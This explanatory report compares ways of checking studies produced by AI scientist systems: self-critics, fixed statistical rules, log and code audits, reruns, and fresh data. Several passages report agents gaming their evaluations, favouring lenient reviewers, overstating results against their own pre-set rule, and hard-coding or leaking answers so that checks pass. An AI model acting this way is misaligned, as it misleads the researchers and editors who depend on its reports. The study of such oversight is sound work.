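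The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and ten pairs is a small sample. GPT-5.5 favoured the AI reviews more than the editors did, which is a reason to discount its perfect score. But the editors' preference was strong, and the human reviewers were paid to do a good job, so the AI reviews were compared against a high standard.

These results are compatible with a pass having little value, because they measure the comments rather than the verdict. A review can list a paper's three serious faults among fifteen trivial ones and then recommend acceptance. An author who knows the subject can pick out the serious faults, but a program that reads only the score gets almost no useful information. The agents in the shadow evaluations mostly answered such comments with caveats.

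The editors' preferences also don't show how many serious faults the reviews missed. King and Worthington compared the reviews on criteria such as methods, theory and communication, and didn't plant faults in the papers. If a fault wasn't visible in the draft, both the human and the AI review would have missed it, and the editors would have had no reason to mark either down.

King and Worthington suggest that some journals could no longer routinely use human reviews. An editor would instead receive a dossier with the paper, an AI review and the author's reply to it. This might work well for a human author, who knows what happened in the experiment and can answer the criticism. If the author is an AI scientist system, language models have written all three documents, and the editor still hasn't seen the code.

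## Checks inside the system and checks outside it

An editor who gets the code along with the paper can check far more, but the AI scientist system also wrote the code and decided what to log. How much a check adds depends partly on how much of it the system controls. The system controls less of the check in each successive row of this table, which lists faults that the mushroom study might have.

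| Check | What the system still controls | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own verification step | The evidence and the verdict | Scores that jump around between identical runs | A missing control that none of its agents thought of |
| A fixed statistical rule | The choice of tests | Testing until a lucky result turns up | Tests that the extra pictures alone would pass |
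| An audit of the logs and code | What goes into the logs | Choosing the shade of grey on the test set | A run that the system never logged |
| A rerun by others | The original code and data | Numbers that the code doesn't produce | An unfair comparison, which repeats exactly |
| A measurement on unseen data | Only the finished program | A score inflated by leakage or selection | A real gain with the wrong explanation |

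The other checks are still needed alongside the last one. New photographs can show that the new program is better, but not that greyness is the reason. Someone who only reads the plan might notice that it has no colour duplicates.

### The system's own critic

*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research system that EvoMap built around a verification step. One set of agents produces a result, and another decides whether it is valid. A reviewer agent checks whether the code and the protocol still fit the hypothesis, and a critic agent judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The critic starts with an empty memory. It receives the hypothesis, the plan, the output files and the criteria, but none of the reasoning behind the result, so it has less reason to defend an early mistake. It answers "pass", "partial" or "fail", and anything short of a pass sends the work back for diagnosis, revision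 or a rerun.

In the clearest example, the system had to multiply two large matrices in under 200 milliseconds. The relative error could be at most 0.00001, and the times of ten runs had to vary by less than 20%. The first attempt was fast and accurate enough, but its times varied too much. The system found that it had measured CPU time, which adds up the work of all the processor's threads, instead of elapsed time. After the correction, the multiplication took 3.4 milliseconds.

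A system that looked only at speed and accuracy would have missed this error. But the task required stable measurements from the start, and the timing error happened to make them unstable. If CPU time had always been twice the elapsed time, the result would have passed. The check worked because the error affected something the system was already measuring. This kind of check would not catch a missing control in the mushroom study, because the scores look the same without it.

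EvoMap also gave AutoResearch and four other systems the same two tasks. One was the matrix multiplication, and the other was to improve a program that matches satellite images with captions. EvoMap then audited the files and counted "issue events".

| System | Issues, image matching | Issues, matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch | 5 | 4 |
| R&D-Agent | 11 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 15 | 7 |
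| Agent Laboratory | 18 | 5 |
| The AI Scientist | 27 | 8 |

These counts are weak evidence that the critic helps. The developers audited their own system alongside its competitors, and they don't define an issue event, so a typing error and an invented table might each count as one. A system that does more work also has more chances to make mistakes. The gap between 4 and 5 is too small to be meaningful. The gap between 5 and 27 probably isn't due to chance, but AutoResearch differs from The AI Scientist in many ways besides its critic. EvoMap doesn't report a run of AutoResearch with the critic switched off, which would have isolated the critic's effect.

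The image-matching result has a similar weakness. AutoResearch added three components one at a time, and the score rose from 32.84 to 33.89, then 34.04, then 34.69. The second component added only 0.15 points, which could easily be noise, and the paper gives no spread across seeds. EvoMap still treats the steady rise as direct evidence that each component contributes.

The system does seem able to stop a project that isn't working. On a contest task about recognising tweets that report disasters, it had to reach a score of 0.835. It raised its score from 0.763 to 0.805, then ended the project with a negative result when further changes hardly helped. A target fixed in advance makes this easier, because the system can't redefine success after it gets its score.

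Having several critics doesn't help much if the system decides which one to believe. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* notes that the agents in the shadow evaluations gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that, without being told to, agents gamed their evaluations more often on open-ended research tasks than on narrow coding tasks.

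### A fixed rule for when the evidence is enough

The agents in POPPER do not decide when to declare a hypothesis confirmed. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) named the system after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute claims.

POPPER starts from the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. In one example, this is "the gene ZAP70 does not regulate the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. One agent works out something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test of it. A second agent runs the test and returns a p-value, p. POPPER then converts p into an evidence score called an e-value:

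e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The published example fits κ = ½, which makes the e-value 1 / (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests:

E = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × …

POPPER stops and confirms the hypothesis as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false confirmation. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If E stays below the threshold, POPPER runs another test, up to a set limit. If E is still below the threshold at that limit, the hypothesis remains unconfirmed, which does not mean it has been refuted.

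Each test is like a bet against the null hypothesis, with the e-value as the payout on a $1 stake. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most $1, so the bets are fair at best. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all her money on each new bet then has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when she decides to stop.

An agent that keeps testing until it finds p < 0.05 has no such protection. If it runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis, it has a 23% chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.95⁵). POPPER limits the false positive rate to 5% for any number of tests, but requires stronger evidence. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach the threshold of 20 by itself.

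The limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so a system that works through fifty ideas can still collect a few false confirmations.

### When the tests are about something else

The guarantee holds only if every test is relevant, meaning that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the test's "no effect" statement is true as well. Suppose the mushroom researcher's null hypothesis is that greyness doesn't help, and each test compares the program trained with grey copies to the program trained on the original 600 photographs alone. The extra pictures may improve the score even if greyness does nothing. Two such tests on different collections of mushrooms, each with p = 0.01, give 5 × 5 = 25. POPPER would then stop and wrongly conclude that greyness helps, even though its arithmetic was correct.

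If a test is irrelevant to the hypothesis and there is no effect for it to find, it doesn't raise the chance of a false confirmation above α. It usually lowers E, though, and makes a true hypothesis harder to confirm.

The published example about ZAP70 may contain the harmful kind:

| Test | p-value | e-value (κ = ½) | Published running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
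| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's? | None | – | – |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

(The last total is half of what the formula gives, which fits if POPPER scored the failed third test as p = 1.)

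The second test is the doubtful one. ZAP70 and many genes of the interleukin-2 pathway are active mainly in immune cells, so their activity would rise and fall together across tissues because some tissues contain more immune cells, whether or not ZAP70 regulates anything. Without this test, the total would be about 5.8, or 11.5 if the failed test didn't lower it. Both are below 20, the threshold at α = 5%, so POPPER would have kept testing. ZAP70 may well regulate interleukin-2, but the correlation isn't good evidence that it does.

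Huang and colleagues recognise that their method depends on each test being relevant to the hypothesis. Their design agent criticises its own proposals, and a language model then judges whether each test is relevant. They say these checks approximately meet that condition. The 5% is therefore a mathematical limit only as long as the language model judges relevance correctly, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at choosing relevant comparisons.

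The agents must also choose each test without having seen its data, and their training must be independent of that data. This is hard to guarantee for the large public databases that POPPER used, because a language model may have been trained on papers about them.

In trials across six fields, POPPER, a 2025 system, kept false confirmations under control and found more true effects than existing methods did. Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, all with PhD-level training, did about as well as POPPER on biological hypotheses but took roughly ten times as long. POPPER is most useful for a system that would otherwise keep running tests until one came out positive.

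### Reading the logs and the code

An auditor with the trace log can see choices that don't appear in a critic's verdict or an e-value. To measure how much this helps, Luo and colleagues collected 200 cases for each of the four faults they had studied in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each case twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the logs and the code.

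| Fault | Paper alone: flawed cases flagged | Paper alone: sound cases flagged | With logs and code: flawed cases flagged | With logs and code: sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

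The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. It improved most on data leakage, which is often visible in the code but not in the paper. Post-hoc selection remained the hardest problem to catch, although the log listed the discarded runs. The auditor always got the logs and code together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

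In the test, half the cases were flawed. Suppose that only 20% of the studies that a journal receives are. Of 1,000 studies, 200 are then flawed and the auditor flags about 157 of them. It also flags 240 of the 800 sound ones. The share of flagged studies that are really flawed is

157 / (157 + 240) ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

The auditor clears 603 studies, of which 43 (about 7%) are flawed. A clean audit therefore usefully lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 7%. A flag raises it only to 39%, so an editor who rejected every flagged study would mostly reject sound ones. If the auditor had only the paper, 21% of flagged studies and 19% of cleared ones would be flawed, and the editor would learn almost nothing from the audit.

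Even these figures come from checking for one fault at a time, with separate instructions for each. A journal would want to check for all four. If the false alarms were independent, a completely sound study would have a 77% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73).

Some faults, such as leakage, were too rare in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and altered the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no model can find a step that is missing from the log. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters most when a system writes its own log.

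The log should come from the software that runs the experiments, and the auditor should not be able to change it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a careful arrangement in which each auditor works in a fresh, read-only environment without network access. However, its test of whether an audit agent helps human experts has only four people per group, too few to detect anything but a very large benefit.

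A judge can also be so strict that its overall verdict carries no information. *Beyond fabrication* analyses 540 published judgments of papers by AI research agents, and none of the papers passed. The judge failed 450 on integrity, found 86 incomplete and rated 4 below the scientific standard. Its results on separate criteria are more informative. The code didn't match the paper in 52% of the checks, and the judge couldn't trace a number to its source in 38%. It recorded selective reporting in only 5% and a dishonest baseline in 8%. These faults may be rare, but the judge may also have missed some, because selection was the fault that Luo and colleagues' auditor missed most often.

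The rate at which the judge found mismatches between paper and code varied widely by agent. It was 0% for the agent based on GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 56% and 84% for the other six. Agents that worked longer on a task didn't do better once the analysis allowed for differences between agents and tasks.

### Running the code again

An outsider who reruns the code doesn't have to trust the log, but even a perfect rerun repeats any flaws in the experiment's design.

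In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the first drafts of five agent-written studies and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them, but its main objections were about what the numbers meant. In one study, the correction under test had almost nothing to correct, so the finding of no effect was predictable. In another, the same database supplied both the true answers and the labels being checked against them.

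The most serious fault was in a study whose regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. The agent claimed that embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the items in the data, improved its predictions. But its planned controls, which used shuffled embeddings and other random seeds, changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying its claim if this happened, but it ignored the rule in the paper's abstract. The reviewer could object because the rule had been recorded. The agent then restated its main result to say that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

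The agents fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 points and partly adopted the other 11. In some cases they ran planned conditions they had left out, so the criticism changed the experiments as well as the wording.

Whoever supplies the code can also influence where a rerun starts. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that checked papers using author-written checklists. One checklist gave an estimate of six to ten hours for the first stage of the computation and a separate command for the later analysis. Starting at the later stage saves time but leaves the first stage's output unchecked. An agent without such directions went back to the code that had generated a paper's data. The table of results reproduced correctly, but that code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

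Tests of individual claims have the same limit. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents ARATest, which turns a paper's claims into tests that agents can run. ARATest found two errors that the tested papers' authors confirmed, but its developers warn that passing the tests doesn't certify a claim.

### Criticisms turned into code

A reviewer learns more from a rerun that changes something. The largest trial of this comes from a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The Russian report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that shared a server for their papers from 19 August to 12 November 2026. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, discussed them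 in chat rooms and founded a journal.

The agents kept good records. Their ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

A guest editor at the journal then took 276 criticisms by referees, turned them into scripts and ran them on the studies' data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms run | Overturned the headline conclusion |
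|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the criticisms that referees labeled major overturned the conclusion, compared with one in five of those labeled minor. The labels were therefore somewhat informative, but a reader of the reviews couldn't have known which major criticisms would overturn the conclusion. An agent that answers minor criticism only with a caveat would sometimes keep a conclusion that a short script could overturn, and the agents in the shadow evaluations usually answered it that way.

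The result counts criticisms, not studies. Several criticisms can concern one study, and referees presumably aimed them at weak points, so the result doesn't mean that half of the 936 studies were wrong. The scripts may also contain errors.

Referees who read only the text did much worse and, according to the journal editor, "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely when the flaw was uncorrected.

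During an outage, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious gap in each within 15 minutes. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, examined its own study and found that answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

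Running the code helped less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Rerunning the code doesn't correct this mistake because it returns the same p-value.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that the preprint has not been peer reviewed, all the studies were computational, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. Ahmad and Schmidgall work for alphaXiv, which ran the platform. Maier adds that many agents used the same families of models and shared blind spots, so even the criticisms that the editor ran may have missed the same faults.

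In a blinded comparison, two Gemini models scored 202 of the agents' papers about 2 points out of 10 higher for rigour than similar preprints by people. This is weak evidence, since the judges saw only text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication process, and the papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. Giving half of those 34 laboratories the same process would help test whether it caused the advantage.

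### Data that the system never saw

The system plays no part in scoring on the heated-plate benchmark. Weston and colleagues generated the test tasks after finishing development of the benchmark and froze the tasks before any model saw them.

Before running any model, they also tested the measure by scoring simple programs they had written, each with a known strategy. One was given the truth, one used a careful strategy, and others took a typical shortcut or fitted the simulator naively. The programs' scores fell in the intended order on every type of task.

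A measure outside the system's control can still be the wrong one to use. The temperature predictions in this benchmark and the inefficient PyTorch baselines in the kernel benchmark both showed this.

In ordinary research nobody has a record of the true answer, so the nearest equivalent is fresh data that somebody else collects after the system has committed to its final method. Testing on such data removes the inflation from post-hoc selection and exposes most leaks. To test the explanation as well, whoever collects the data has to run the colour-duplicate program on them.

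### What to ask for, and what it costs

The easiest check to ask for is a plan dated before the first result. It should name the main comparison, the rival explanation that the control is meant to exclude, and the result that would count against the claim. The study of embeddings shows why this helps, because the reviewer could hold the agent to the rule it had set.

A reader should then ask for the complete list of runs, with the settings, seed and scores of each, and for the code that leads from the raw data to the tables. These are easy to provide, because storage is cheap and the system has already done the computing. Investigating the alarms takes more work. Suppose an expert needs two hours per study and makes no mistakes. Checking all 1,000 studies from the earlier example takes 2,000 hours and finds all 200 flawed ones, at 10 hours each. Checking only the 397 that the auditor flags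 takes 794 hours and finds 157 flawed ones, at about 5 hours each, but leaves the other 43 unexamined.

The agents' journal paid $52.65 for 1,408 AI reviews, or less than 4 cents each. An independent rerun costs more, but it has to repeat only the final experiment, not the whole search that led to it. For studies like those in ResearchArena, which cost about $9 in total, a rerun is a small expense. For a study that took weeks on many processors, a reader may have to settle for a rerun of the later stages and a spot check of the earlier ones.

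The missing control is often easy to run but hard to think of. In the mushroom study, it requires training one more program with five seeds, but somebody first has to suspect that the extra pictures matter. In an unfamiliar study, an expert in the subject may need an hour or a week to find the equivalent.

Fresh data usually take the most work to get. If labelling a photograph takes ten seconds, the 2,600 that the mushroom researcher needs for a 3-point gain would take about seven hours, plus the time to find the mushrooms. A drug study would need new cells, new doses and weeks in a laboratory. It therefore makes sense to ask for fresh data last, once checks of the plan, the logs and the rerun have turned up no reason to drop the claim.
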